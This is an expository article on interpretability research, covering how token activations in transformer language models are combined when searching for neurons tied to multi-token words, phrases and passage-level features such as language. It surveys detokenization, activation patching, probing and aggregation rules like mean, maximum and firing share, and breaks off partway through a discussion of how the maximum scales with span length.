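# Finding neurons that encode multi-token features in language models

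## Tokens, neurons and features that span several tokens

Large language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A model has thousands or millions of small computing elements called neurons. At every token, each neuron has a value, called its activation. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, look for neurons whose activations follow a property of the text that a person would recognise, such as its language or subject.

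Most tokenizers split the phrase "social security" into two tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example of a phrase whose words mean something very different together than apart. A researcher who wants a neuron for the phrase can label every place where it occurs, but each neuron then has two activations per label, one at "social" and one at "security". The researcher has to pick one or combine the two into a single number, a step known as aggregation or pooling, and this choice affects which neurons the search finds.

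### From text to a table of activations

Token boundaries depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. "Harvard" is a single token after a space, but without the space it becomes "Har" and "vard". Under byte pair encoding, a widely used method, a token can cover at most a full word (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026, *Faster Superword Tokenization*). Some newer tokenizers drop that limit. *SuperBPE* (2025) describes one that can store several words as a single token, on the grounds that expressions such as "search engine" function as single units of meaning. So a phrase that is a multi-token feature in one model can be an ordinary token in another.

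The models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. This vector starts out representing only the token itself, and attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers then take turns adding to it. Attention layers take information from one token's residual stream and write it to another's (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the model's parameters, perform the same computation at every position separately.

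In GPT-style models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "social" are the same whether the next word is "security" or "media". At "security", an MLP layer can respond to the whole phrase if an attention layer has already moved information about "social" to that position. Researchers call this combining of tokens into one representation "detokenization".

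A neuron, in the sense used here, is one element of an MLP layer's activations just after the nonlinearity. Its activation at one position is

a = σ(W·h + b)

where h is the residual stream vector at that position (after a rescaling step), W is the neuron's own list of input weights, b is a constant and σ is a nonlinear function. The simplest common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The models of Gurnee and colleagues use GELU, a smoother relative. The activation then multiplies a fixed output vector, and the layer adds up these weighted vectors from all its neurons and writes the sum back to the residual stream.

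An example in the appendix of Gurnee and colleagues' paper shows how a neuron that takes input from only one position can detect a two-token sequence. Suppose the stream at the current position carries a signal x, equal to 1 if the previous token was "social", and a signal y, equal to 1 if the current token is "security". A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) has activation 1 when both signals are present and 0 otherwise.

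Many newer models use a gated MLP, so the formula needs a correction. As *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes, each neuron in a gated MLP has two lists of input weights, and the layer multiplies σ(W_gate·h) by W_up·h before applying the output weights. Unlike the output of a ReLU or GELU, this product can be strongly negative. A rule such as "take the largest activation" may therefore miss a neuron that signals a feature with a large negative activation.

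Running a text through a model gives one table of activations per MLP layer, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. With invented numbers, part of such a table could look like this:

| Token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| social | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| security | 2.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| number | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Neuron A stands out in the "security" row and neuron B in the "social" row, but B would have the same value there if the next word were "media". Averaging the two rows ranks A first (1.2), C second (0.9) and B third (0.8), although C is active throughout the sentence and may have nothing to do with the phrase. In a real search, researchers also compare these values with values from texts that lack the phrase. This helps to rule out C, but they still have to decide what to compare.

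Real tables of activations are much larger. The biggest model in the 2023 study has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, or 524,288 in total, so a 512-token passage yields about 8.4 million activations per layer. If the passage is labelled "French", all of those activations share that label.

Some methods avoid collapsing the rows. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traces how parts of a model interact on a given input, and treats the same neuron at two token positions as two separate units. This suits sentences that follow a template, where a given position always holds the same kind of word. It is much less practical for searching thousands of texts of different lengths, where the twelfth token in one text doesn't correspond to the twelfth in another.

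### Three kinds of multi-token feature

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last, partly because a network might use properties that people do not yet understand. Gurnee and colleagues instead define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise. This is practical because a search needs labelled examples, but the model may categorise inputs differently from the person who wrote the labels.

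Multi-token features differ in how the label relates to the tokens under it, and it helps to keep three cases apart.

**Fixed phrases.** "Prime factors" is always the same two tokens in the same order. The 2023 study includes 21 such phrases, including "blood pressure", "living room" and "side effects", chosen because the pair means something different from either word. The last token is a natural place to look, since it is the first position at which the model has the complete phrase. Neither word is enough to identify the phrase on its own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with "black hole" and "black coffee", which share a token but have little else in common. Order also matters, and adding or averaging the vectors for the individual words loses it, giving the same result for "black hole" and "hole black".

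**Delimited spans.** A person's name or a paper's title has a beginning and an end, but its length and tokens vary. A full name takes up at least two tokens, and most surnames break into several. For titles, Gurnee and colleagues used the source code of scientific papers and counted every token inside the title as an example of the feature, leaving out the surrounding formatting commands. For facts about people, such as occupation or gender, they used only the surname tokens, because a neuron could otherwise respond to the gender suggested by a first name rather than to knowledge of who the person is.

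Some features are properties of a whole passage, such as being in French or being Python code. They apply to hundreds of tokens at once and don't depend on any particular one. Many of those tokens show no sign of the feature. For example, a French speech contains numbers and foreign names, and a Python file contains comments in English. The code files in the 2023 study often opened with licence text, so the researchers skipped the first 50 tokens of each file. These features have no obvious last token to read, and the relevant neuron may be inactive on a token picked at random.

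Capitalisation raises none of these difficulties, because whether a token begins with a capital letter is a property of that token alone. Each label matches exactly one row of the table, which the researcher can use unchanged. The same is true of "contains a digit". Part of speech depends on context, since "run" can be a noun or a verb, but the label still applies to a single token if the tokenizer hasn't split the word. The researcher needs to aggregate rows only when one label covers several of them, not whenever a label depends on context.

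### Probes, ablation and superposition

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict whether a feature is present. If a probe succeeds on texts it has not seen, the activations contain information about the feature. An ordinary linear probe uses all the neurons in a layer, whereas a k-sparse probe uses at most k of them, so a probe with k = 1 identifies a single neuron. A probe's success shows only a correlation. The model may not use the information the probe found, or the neuron may respond to something else that tends to accompany the feature in the dataset.

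Ablation tests whether the model uses a neuron. The researcher fixes the neuron's activation at a constant, runs the model again and measures how much worse it predicts the text. The constant is usually zero, but Arora and colleagues prefer the neuron's average activation over a dataset, because zero may push the model into a state that never arises in normal operation. If predictions get worse only on French text, that is evidence that the model uses the neuron for French. A small effect is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the neuron, because other neurons may carry the same information.

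A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones, for instance "prime factors" and a dozen other phrases. The distinction depends on what counts as related, since a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons could be considered a cutlery neuron. Monosemanticity is much easier to refute than to establish, because a single rare exception is enough to refute it.

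The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like weak activation of its neighbours. This is less of a problem for rare features, which seldom occur together.

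Multi-token features are plausible candidates for superposition because there are so many of them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 probably has information on more people than it has neurons (about five million), and nearly every full name is a multi-token feature. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though, because a layer with as many neurons as features could still have neurons that respond to several features if the features' directions did not align with individual neurons.

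### Why look at single neurons

Even if features are directions, researchers have a reason to examine individual neurons. The nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately, so the output depends on the choice of axes. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). No such function acts on the separate coordinates of the residual stream, so one could rotate the whole stream, along with the weights that connect to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore say that MLP activations have a privileged basis. This makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful than arbitrary directions, but doesn't guarantee that any given neuron is.

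Some direct evidence supports studying individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that the 50 best single neurons in a layer predicted the two-word phrases better than the 50 best of a set of random combinations of neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and more recent model, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. Neurons performed about as well on this test as sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express activations as a larger set of more interpretable features. Verb agreement is a narrow test, but the result weakens the case for dismissing neurons in advance.

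Even the residual stream is less neutral between directions than the theory predicts. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts each weight on its own scale. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and found that the existing axes matched those of other models slightly better than randomly rotated axes did, with an average correlation of 0.27 against 0.25. The best possible rotation did far better than either. The measurements required averaging activations over each sentence and leaving out the first token and any final punctuation, whose activations were often so large that they inflated the results.

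### The 2023 study

Much of what follows builds on the work of Gurnee and colleagues, who searched for over 100 features in seven models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained these models on the same data in the same order, which makes it easier to attribute differences between them to size. However, the study covers only one family, and its largest model is small by current standards. The features include capital letters, parts of speech, phrases, people's occupations, human languages and programming languages, so the study covers all three kinds of multi-token feature as well as single-token ones.

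The researchers warn that multi-token features often need aggregations that "can further weaken the specificity of the result". In their example, a neuron that is active on every French token will have a high average over a French passage, but so will one that is active only on French nouns or only on French verbs. Someone who looks only at the average cannot distinguish these neurons and may give all three the same name.

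## Where the meaning of a multi-token word is stored in the model

In a GPT-style model, the last token of a phrase is normally the first position that can represent the whole phrase. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Space Needle". "Space" could also begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so the model cannot attach information about Seattle to it until "Needle" appears.

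A model can also represent a multi-token phrase before or after its last token. After "The", "E" and "iff", few continuations other than "Eiffel Tower" are likely, so the model may already represent the tower two tokens before the phrase ends. Attention layers can also copy information about a finished phrase to later tokens. Left-to-right order limits where a model could represent the whole phrase, but doesn't guarantee that it does. In principle, the model could leave the pieces at their own positions for later tokens to collect separately. Experiments are needed to determine whether models do combine the pieces at the last token.

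### The detokenization hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "detokenization" in *Softmax Linear Units*. They trained models of up to 64 layers with an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret, then looked at the texts on which individual neurons were most active. Many neurons in early layers responded to multi-token words, becoming active at the end of the word. One was active on "ing" when the token before it was "Trend". Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, describe another example from the 2022 paper, neurons for "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

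Based on such cases, Elhage and colleagues suggested that, roughly, early layers turn tokens into words and phrases, middle layers handle more abstract properties, and late layers turn words back into tokens for output. One late neuron was active on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", the next token in "stragglers". Because this neuron is active on the word's first token, a search that checks activations only on last tokens would miss it.

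They called the whole account "very preliminary" and based it on a quick inspection of each neuron's strongest activations. They later warned that such examples show only what a neuron does when it is strongly active. They had also made almost no progress with early-layer neurons in ordinary models, so it was unclear how much of the account would apply there.

### What the attention weights show

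For the last token to represent the whole word, an attention layer must first bring in information from the earlier tokens. Kamoda and colleagues looked for this step in the smallest GPT-2 model without running any text through it.

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. Each head computes a score for every earlier position, and the score determines how much information the current position takes from there. In GPT-2 the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. The score is, roughly, a product of the vectors at the two positions, so it expands into separate terms. One of them depends only on which two tokens are involved:

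e_current · W · e_earlier

Here W is a matrix of the head's weights, and the term also includes a rescaling factor. The token vectors and W don't change after training, so one can calculate the term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. With "iens" as the current token, one head gives its two highest scores to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Another head connects "tarian" to "Liber", although GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Libertarian" in a different place. The pattern extends to names. For "Jackson", the top candidates are Peter, Jesse and Michael.

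Each head's scores were tested on whether they picked out token pairs that are frequent in web text, to check that the pattern held beyond a few good examples. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of the twelve heads reached 0.88 and the worst 0.29. The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens. So some heads are set up to take information from a recent token that commonly forms a word with the current one.

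This is evidence about which tokens one small model attends to in one layer. It doesn't show that the model then builds a representation of the word, or explain how the model avoids merging a single-token word with its neighbour.

### Splitting words on purpose

Testing whether a model has combined a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word is easier with a reference for what that representation should be. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, get this reference by artificially splitting words that the tokenizer stores as one token. For example, "table" normally enters the model as a single token, but it can also be entered as "ta" followed by "ble". One can then compare how the model represents the word in each form.

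They call their measure canonicity. It is the cosine similarity between two residual stream vectors, one at the last piece of the split word and one at the intact word:

canonicity = (h_split · h_whole) / (‖h_split‖ ‖h_whole‖)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. In Llama 2-7B, the study's main model, both vectors are taken after layer 30 of 32, when the computation has mostly settled. Layers are numbered from zero, so "layer 1" is the second layer.

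The model tends to treat a split word more like the intact word when the split has high canonicity. Its top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The position of the split can greatly affect the prediction. The model predicts continuations such as "technology" after "ad" and "vanced", much as it does after "advanced", but it predicts "raft" and "iet" after "advance" and "d", apparently treating "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

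The next step used pairs of split words that share one token, where one split succeeds and the other fails. There are two sets, each with more than 6,000 pairs. In the first set, the words share the last token, as in "po" + "or", with a canonicity of 0.91, and "err" + "or", with only 0.48. Any difference at the last position must therefore come from information that attention brought there. In the second set, the words share the first token, as in "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). Almost the same information is available for attention to bring to the last position, so the difference must arise in how the model processes it.

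### Swapping activations between two runs

Busigin and Pinter look for the components responsible using activation patching, which, unlike a probe, tests cause and effect. They run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the second run finish. If the outcome shifts towards that of the first run, the copied activation carried information that affects the outcome.

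Take "poor" and "error". The researchers run the model on "err" + "or" but replace one component's output at "or" with its output from the run on "po" + "or". They then measure how close the final vector is to that of the intact word "poor". The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

share closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Without a patch, the failed splits had an average similarity of 0.44 to their partner's word, compared with 0.91 for the successful splits. Replacing the output of layer-1 attention raised the failed splits' average to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap. No other single component had as large an effect in these pairs, where the first token differs. Patches before layer 1 had no effect because no information about the first token had yet reached the last position.

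Attention moves information between tokens in all text, so the effect might not have been specific to split words. In a control test on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words. Both figures come from a measure that works for either kind of sequence.

In the pairs where the last token differs, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53%. So attention carries a signal about the first token to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the token already there. The neuron computing ReLU(x + y − 1) in the earlier example combines two signals in a similar way, but Busigin and Pinter patch the output of the whole MLP layer and do not examine its neurons.

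The signal from attention is weak, and most of it comes from three heads. Their output has an average cosine similarity of 0.053 to the intact word's input vector, so the model does not yet represent the word at that stage.

Layer 1 is also only part of the explanation, since each patch leaves nearly half of the gap open. The attention patch raised agreement with the intact word's next-token prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, well below the 60.4% that successful splits reach. Zeroing the layer-0 MLP's output did about as much damage as zeroing the layer-1 MLP's. Because Busigin and Pinter selected pairs for a large difference in canonicity, the percentages describe clear successes and failures better than the many splits in between.

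### Longer words and other models

For longer words, the researchers patched the entire residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, to find how early it held enough information to recover the word. In Llama 2-7B, patching closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. The third piece adds three layers to this depth, and each later piece adds less than one.

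The middle tokens of a word pass information about the first token to the last. Busigin and Pinter took a successful run and replaced the residual stream at a middle position with the one from a failed run, in which the token at that position was the same but the first token differed. Any harm at the end of the word must then come from information about the first token that was passing through the middle. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and this window came about one layer later for each step to the right. Corrupting all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. This loss is modest, so a lot of the information reaches the last token directly. The middle positions are also partly redundant, because the joint loss was larger than the sum of the separate ones.

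The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but over depths that varied with the model's positional encoding, which is how a transformer represents word order. Older designs learn a vector for each absolute position and add it to the token vector. RoPE (rotary position embedding) and ALiBi instead build the distance between two tokens into the attention score. The table gives the first layer at which patching the last position closes 80% of the gap.

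| Positional encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

In Busigin and Pinter's summary, RoPE models need 1 to 5 layers and models with learned absolute positions need 5 to 10. They propose that a RoPE head can pick out the previous token directly, whereas the other models must first compute which positions are adjacent, but they have not tested this. The models also differ in other ways. The comparison between GPT-J, which uses RoPE, and GPT-Neo is fairly close to controlled, since they share a tokenizer and training data. GPT-J reaches the threshold for two-token words at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. GPT-J is more than four times as large, but size doesn't explain the pattern elsewhere, since the smallest RoPE model (410 million parameters)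 needs fewer layers than the largest model with learned positions (6.7 billion).

First-layer heads in the smallest GPT-2 already attend more to the right partner token, but in the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the residual stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Attending to the right token seems to be an early step in a longer process, at least in those models.

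The patching experiments used isolated words, but a separate test suggests that the findings are not limited to that setting. The researchers trained a linear probe on isolated split words in Llama 2-7B to predict from layer 2 whether canonicity would end up high or low. On new words inside Wikipedia sentences, the probe scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. This evidence is correlational, and the test was easier because it left out the middle 60% of cases.

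The larger limitation is that the study only uses words that also exist as single tokens, since it needs a single-token version to compare with the split one. This excludes rare words, technical terms and most names, which are the words models have to assemble in ordinary use. Canonicity also measures similarity to the model's own single-token representation rather than understanding, so a model could represent a split word in some other usable way and still be counted as failing.

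### Words that have no single-token form

Two earlier studies cover words that the tokenizer always splits. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama 2-7B distinguishes real words from invented ones. They made the invented words by shuffling the tokens of real words, keeping typical endings such as "ing" last. A simple classifier told the two apart with 89% accuracy from the vector at the last token. From the second-to-last token, in words of three or more tokens, its accuracy was 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Some information is therefore available before the last token, but most of it appears only there.

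They then took the vector at a word's last token, inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote the original word. This worked for 64% of multi-token words with vectors from the best early layers, even though the model had never received such vectors as input. For about 23% of the words, vectors from every layer failed. The model may not have a unified representation of those words, or it may have one that this prompt fails to bring out.

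Attention also changed across layers as expected. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attended heavily to the first token, more than single-token words attended to the token before them. This attention then dropped by up to 90%.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to recover, from the vector at one position, the token at that position and the tokens just before it. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for instance, both "Star" and "Wars" became hard to recover. Other tokens, including non-final tokens of the same names, did not show this pattern. Feucht and colleagues call it erasure and suggest that a representation of the whole name or word overwrites the representations of its individual tokens. The token information may still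 be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Erasure is clear on average but unreliable for identifying particular words. Using it to extract a vocabulary from 500 Wikipedia articles yielded about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2-7B, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. The method missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, though some others were plausible units, such as "gold medalists".

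These studies broadly agree that early attention brings information about the preceding pieces to the last token, where the representation of the whole word forms in the early to middle layers. Their agreement strengthens this finding because the methods have different weaknesses. The patching experiments test causation but only on artificial splits, while the probes and the repetition test use naturally split words but mostly show correlations.

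### Lookup or composition

The studies disagree more on what the MLP layers do. Kaplan and colleagues propose that the model has an inner lexicon from which MLP layers retrieve the word. Using artificially split words such as "eat" + "ing", they found that some MLP layers' outputs at the last token resembled the vector of the intact word. When they removed those outputs, which came from about 5% of the layers for each word, the share of words they could identify from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random made little difference. This result is slightly circular, because they chose the outputs for resembling the word and then tested for that resemblance. They avoided this problem in a second test, which asked the model for the capitals of countries with artificially split names. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% after the targeted removal and to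 74% after the random one.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP does not work by discrete lookup, in which the input matches a stored key and the layer returns the corresponding entry. They multiplied the output of the layer-1 MLP at the last token by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at the normal strength, then declined, with no jump or plateau. They take this to rule out the lookup account, which they attribute to Kaplan and colleagues, among others.

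The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and the same word may be available in more than one layer, and they contrast this with a key-value dictionary. The scaling experiment is also weaker evidence than Busigin and Pinter suggest, because it changes the MLP's output after the layer has computed it. Even if the layer's lookup were all-or-nothing, adding half of the retrieved word vector to the residual stream could still produce a halfway result. A better test would vary the MLP's input and check whether its neurons activate abruptly or gradually.

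If each word had its own entry in the layer, a single neuron might identify it, and a probe limited to one neuron would do well. If the layer composes words from many partial contributions, the same probe may find a neuron that responds to several words or accounts for only part of one word. Both studies intervene on whole MLP outputs, so their results don't show how many neurons a word takes.

### Where to read the activations

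For a word or a short name, a researcher therefore has good reason to read activations at the last token, but the choice of layer also matters. Busigin and Pinter tested models from the Pythia family, which Gurnee and colleagues had searched, and found that the 80% threshold falls at layer 3 for two-token words and layer 6 for four-token words. A neuron in an earlier layer may receive too little information about the first token to distinguish the whole word from its ending.

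The evidence is less certain for fixed phrases such as "social security". They have no single-token form, so nobody can measure their canonicity, and the layer-1 attention patch had little effect on ordinary pairs of words. But names like "Star Wars" show erasure at the last token, and GPT-2's attention heads connect "Michael" to "Jackson" much as they connect "Liber" to "tarian". A phrase with its own meaning probably behaves more like a name than like an ordinary pair such as "the cat". The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word phrases are more direct evidence on this question.

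This evidence does not support reading only the last token of a passage, because the mechanism described here is local. The heads favour nearby tokens, and the relays advance about one position per layer, so they could not cover hundreds of tokens in a model with a few dozen layers.

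## What each way of combining token activations discards

When a passage has no single best token at which to read a neuron's activation, a researcher needs a rule that turns the neuron's hundreds of activations into one number. Every rule loses information because many activation patterns produce the same number, and which patterns become indistinguishable depends on the rule.

Let a_j(t) be the activation of neuron j at token t in a span of n tokens, and let z_j be the combined value. These are the common rules:

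| Rule | Value for neuron j |
|---|---|
| First token | z_j = a_j(1) |
| Last token | z_j = a_j(n) |
| Mean | z_j = (1/n) Σ_t a_j(t) |
| Elementwise maximum | z_j = max_t a_j(t) |
| Firing share | z_j = (number of tokens with a_j(t) > 0) / n |
| Learned weights | z_j = Σ_t w_t a_j(t) |

"Elementwise" means that the rule takes the maximum for each neuron separately. The learned weights w_t add up to 1. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, use a standard way of producing them. They train a vector q and give each token a score s_t = q · a(t), where a(t) is the list of all activations at that token. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

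w_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 rules for combining token activations, some of which average only the last few tokens or only certain parts of speech.

### Reading a single token

The first-token rule makes most sense for BERT-style models, in which information moves in both directions and a special opening token serves as a summary of the text. In a GPT-style model, the first token receives no information from the rest of the span, but the rule can still find neurons that respond to the start of a span, such as the late-layer neuron for the "st" of "stragglers".

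Activations at the last token depend partly on that token, so a neuron that was active on most words of a French passage may be inactive on the final full stop. Sarfati and colleagues give another reason for pooling. Each activation contains information about earlier tokens, but in a compressed and filtered form, so combining positions can recover a signal that no single position retains.

### How averaging dilutes a short signal

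In an invented example, neuron A has activation 6 on one token of an n-token span and 0 on the rest, while neuron B has activation 0.5 on every token. The mean is 6/n for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks first in spans shorter than 12 tokens and B ranks first in spans longer than 12. Which neuron looks more important therefore depends only on the length of the span.

Noise makes the effect clearer. Suppose each activation also includes random variation with standard deviation σ, independent from token to token. The mean of n activations then has noise of only σ/√n. If a signal of size m is present on every token, its mean is still m, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

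m / (σ/√n) = √n · (m/σ)

If the signal is present on only one token, its mean is m/n, and the ratio is

(m/n) / (σ/√n) = (1/√n) · (m/σ)

Averaging therefore multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio of a signal on every token by √n, and divides that of a one-token signal by √n. With σ = 1, the two invented neurons compare as follows:

| Tokens in span | Mean of A | Mean of B | Signal-to-noise, A | Signal-to-noise, B |
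|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 512 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 11.3 |

When a signal is on k of the n tokens, averaging changes the ratio by a factor of k/√n compared with reading a single active token. Averaging is therefore better whenever k is larger than √n. In a 512-token passage, that means at least 23 active tokens, less than 5% of them. A neuron that responds to nouns easily reaches this number, unlike one that responds to a single name.

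Averaging helps less in practice because neighbouring tokens share a topic and style, so their noise is not independent. If the noise at any two tokens had a correlation of 0.1, averaging 512 tokens would improve the ratio for neuron B about threefold instead of 23-fold.

Tokens unrelated to the feature also cause dilution. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish high-stakes from low-stakes requests. The chat template, the fixed formatting around each message, made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and was the same in both classes. If the activations on those tokens did not differ between the classes, including them would shrink the difference in means to 47% of its size. Bajwa and Poesio left the template out, which is simple but requires knowing in advance which tokens are irrelevant.

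Researchers who trace circuits, the sets of connected components that perform a task, face the same problem. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) studied scores that estimate how much each connection in a model affects its output. Adding up the scores over all positions favours connections with small effects in many places over those with one large effect. They ranked connections in the smallest GPT-2 model by the sum of the absolute scores, and again by the largest absolute score at any position. The two lists of the top 1% differed by 17.5%, whereas lists made with the same rule on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.6%. The choice of rule had a much larger effect than the choice of examples, though this doesn't establish which list is better.

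### Different neurons with the same average

To illustrate Gurnee and colleagues' warning about French nouns, suppose one neuron has activation 2 on French nouns, which make up 20% of the tokens, and 0 on all other tokens. Another has activation 0.4 on every French token. Both have a mean of 0.4 over a French passage, so they would be equally useful to a probe trained on passage means for detecting French.

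Other rules distinguish these two neurons but give the same value to other neurons that behave differently. The maximum is 2 for the noun neuron and 0.4 for the other, but it would also be 2 for a neuron that reached that activation on a single word per passage and was inactive elsewhere. The firing share is 20% for the noun neuron and 100% for the other, but it doesn't measure how strongly a neuron fires. Recording both the mean and the firing share is more informative than recording either alone, because dividing the mean by the firing share gives the average activation on the tokens where the neuron fires.

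Even together, both numbers could not distinguish a noun neuron from a verb neuron if nouns and verbs were equally common. The mean, the maximum and the firing share all ignore which tokens produced the activations. To find out which tokens did, the researcher has to go back to the individual tokens, as Gurnee and colleagues did for their French neuron.

### Counting how often a neuron fires

Firing share has become a common way to look for neurons that respond to particular languages. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a method that calculates each neuron's firing share in every language, rescales the shares so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

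entropy = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the rescaled share for language k. The entropy is low when a neuron fires mostly in one or two languages. It depends only on the relative sizes of the shares, so a neuron that fired on one French token in 10,000 and never in other languages would get a perfect score. The method therefore also requires the original share to exceed a threshold.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) use the same calculation, and the second paper specifies that the average runs over all the tokens in a language's corpus. This average also discards how a neuron's activations are spread across documents. A neuron that fires throughout one French document in five can have the same share as a neuron that fires on every fifth token of every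 document, although the first may well respond to a topic.

A firing share also treats an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 6, and it counts all negative activations as "not firing", whatever their size. Suppose a neuron is positive on every token in seven languages, with activations around 2 in French and 0.1 in the others. Its firing share is 100% in all seven, so its entropy is as high as possible and the method rejects it, even though its activation identifies French almost perfectly.

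*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether this lost information matters. Its method measures how much the full distribution of a neuron's activations in one language overlaps with the distribution in another, and selects neurons for which one language, or a small group of languages, stands apart from the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the English neurons chosen by the entropy method caused no measurable damage, while ablating those chosen by the new method raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, a large increase. Some of the new method's English neurons were distinctive only in their negative activations. These activations are small, because the study measures each neuron at the output of its gate, where the SiLU nonlinearity cannot go below about −0.28, but they can still carry information about the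 language.

Averaged over seven languages, the new method's neurons caused 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as the entropy method's. This figure overstates the new method's advantage, because the entropy method selected more neurons (4,587 against 2,972) and a larger set tends to include weaker ones. With equal numbers of neurons, the new method's ratio of damage in the target languages to damage in other languages was still 4 to 8 times as high. But it was only 1.1 to 1.9 times as high when compared with a revised entropy method, which also favours neurons that fire often in at least one language. Firing shares do discard useful information, but much of the original entropy method's weakness in Llama came from how it used the shares.

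### How the maximum depends on length

The maximum avoids dilution, since an activation of 6 remains 6 however many zeros surround it. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) took each neuron's maximum over a sentence "to be invariant to length", then tested how well this maximum predicted whether the sentence contained a given concept. The maximum gives one value per neuron for a sentence of any length, but that value tends to be larger for longer texts because the neuron has more chances to fire by accident.

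If a neuron has a probability p of a stray firing at each token, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^n

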